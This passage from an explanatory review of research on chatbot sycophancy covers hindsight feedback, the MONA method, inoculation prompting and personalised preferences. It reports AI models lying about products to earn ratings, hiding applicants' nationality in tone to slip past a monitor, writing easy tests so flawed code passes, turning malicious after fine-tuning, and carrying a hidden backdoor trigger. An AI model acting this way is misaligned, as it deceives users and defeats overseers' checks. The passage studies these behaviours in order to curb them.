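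Another way to improve feedback is to collect it later. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated a conversation only after seeing a simulation of its consequences.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that a particular television has it, leaving the customer 90% sure that it does. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives the chatbot a good rating. Once the customer learns that the television isn't 8K, the value is −1. A rating given then doesn't reward the lie, because the lie changed only what the customer expected.

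The method uses a language model to simulate consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical. That model must not receive the chatbot's claims, because they could influence the simulated outcome too. The simulation can still be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't get a higher reward by making it less accurate.

In one study, researchers trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses, with a larger Llama model simulating both the customers and the outcomes of their choices. When customers rated conversations immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but the value of their choices fell. When they gave ratings after seeing the outcomes, both improved.

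Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a shopping task, half for each version of the chatbot. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could return the product. In the table, an unsuitable purchase scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

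| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for companies that rely on thumbs-ups. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

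The improvement was smaller for sycophancy outside the shopping task. On one benchmark, where a lower score is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained in hindsight 0.667. Learning not to lie about products evidently does little to stop a model from echoing users' opinions.

### Removing the reward for later effects

Training on one turn at a time removes the direct incentive to change users so that they give higher ratings later, but it also removes the incentive to ask a question whose answer will be useful three turns later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and those of later steps, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … Their method credits it with r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be,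 made without seeing what the step led to.

In one experiment, a Gemini model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

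With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the team swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions got much worse, which confirmed that it had been using them. With the new method, swapping nationalities had no effect. The reward for the final decision was not used to train the rewriting step, so training did not reinforce hiding a signal there.

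In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with the new method scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

A conversation has the same structure when an early message prepares the user to approve of a later one. But Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix sycophancy within a single reply. It also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step being judged.

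Training this way loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. The team's example is move 37 in a 2016 Go match, which at first baffled experts but helped the program AlphaGo win. An equivalent in conversation might be a tutor who lets a pupil struggle for ten minutes. An overseer who understands teaching could approve of this in advance, but one who doesn't would discourage it. The team thinks this loss outweighs the benefit for now and advises against training current systems this way.

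### A conflict between two remedies

Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback specifically, because it makes approval depend on what happens later. To test this kind of approval, they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision in the loan task and used the result in place of the overseer's judgement. The model went back to hinting at nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to the hints.

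Which method is safer depends on whether the conversation can change the standard used to judge success. It can't in the shopping task, because nothing the chatbot says changes whether a television has 8K resolution. When a chatbot gives emotional support, much of the outcome is the person's state of mind, which the conversation can change. A hindsight rating then resembles Carroll and colleagues' final reward, under which the flattering reply had its largest advantage in the two-turn example.

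Ratings given in hindsight can also come too early. The simulated transplant patient who felt wonderful after skipping a dose would approve of the advice if he rated it at that point. The simulation has to continue until the harm appears, and someone has to know roughly how long that takes.

### Keeping a bad lesson from spreading

Sometimes developers can't remove an unwanted behaviour from the training data and have to limit what the model learns from it. Inoculation prompting does this by training the model with an instruction to show the behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model is used.

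*Inoculation Prompting* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. The paper's explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to make Spanish a general habit.

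The same approach also helps with a more serious effect, in which fine-tuning on code with security flaws can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect, although the model still learned to write flawed code. The approach suits developers who mainly want to stop a behaviour from spreading to other contexts, but it wouldn't remove a narrow habit of flattering users.

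Inoculation even worked against a hidden trigger that the developer couldn't identify. The team trained a model to misbehave whenever a special marker appeared in the user's message. An instruction saying the assistant was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared largely prevented this, while one that didn't mention a trigger was much less effective. The method might also help with the model that manipulated 2% of users, since that model relied on a cue too, but a developer would first have to suspect the cue existed.

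Inoculated models still misbehaved on rare occasions, and some ordinary instructions about writing code brought the broader misbehaviour back. Changing a single word in the inoculation could also weaken the protection. The experiments used only fine-tuning on examples, though the team cites separate work that found a similar technique useful in reinforcement learning.

### Why not ignore users' reactions?

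A developer could avoid many of these problems by training only on paid annotators' judgements. But Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a few thousand annotators can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. Most work in English and come from Western, educated populations. If 60% of them like direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. A programmer fixing a bug and a student seeing the same code for the first time also rightly want different explanations.

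Gârbacea wants models to learn individual preferences, and cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on a benchmark of writing tasks. Users also know things that annotators don't. For example, someone who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted can report a harm that nobody else could see.

The strongest reason for caution is a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect rewards to favour sycophancy more when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that shares it, while an independent annotator may not have the same misconception. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but it would apply to all feedback from users, since they rate replies to their own prompts.

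Gârbacea accepts that a model with detailed information about someone could manipulate them, and might gradually shift their preferences to suit its owner. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which models may adapt their style, tone and level of detail, but need safeguards on sensitive subjects and must keep the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. She adds that models that follow averaged preferences also influence people, by pushing them all towards the same norms.

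This division is sensible, but its boundary is hard to enforce. She lets a model adapt emphasis as well as style and tone, yet a change of emphasis was enough to do harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices. Every sentence in such a reply could be accurate. Tone looks safer to adapt, since a friendly tone made no significant difference to people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

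### When a model resists too much

That result also suggests that a less sycophantic model needn't be cold. Some users did complain that GPT-5 felt cold after GPT-4o, which shows their preference but doesn't establish whether the change harmed them. The studies discussed here don't measure whether a more critical chatbot leaves people lonelier or less willing to ask for help.

It may cost the developer customers, though, since people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were more willing to return to the agreeable model.

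There is better evidence for the danger of needless disagreement. In Lee's experiment, being challenged raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 5.7 points, because more of its answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If a developer trained the model to ignore every challenge, it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only how often it abandons correct answers. But it would also stop correcting its mistakes and lose the 5.7-point gain. A fair test of any remedy therefore has to include cases where the user is right to object.

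### Tests with real people

Of the remedies proposed here, only hindsight feedback has been tested in a controlled trial where people exchanged several messages with a chatbot. The minimax-regret results come from mazes, the short-horizon results from coding, loan applications and a small grid world, and the inoculation results from prompts written for testing. Meta's more cautious optimisation reached real users in long conversations, but the company measured whether they were more engaged, not whether the chatbot had stopped flattering them.

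Even the hindsight trial involved very little conversation. Participants had two rounds to choose questions from a short menu, and the chatbot gave prewritten replies. They could ask about a television's resolution or its price, but they couldn't tell the chatbot it was wrong, confide in it or come back the next day.
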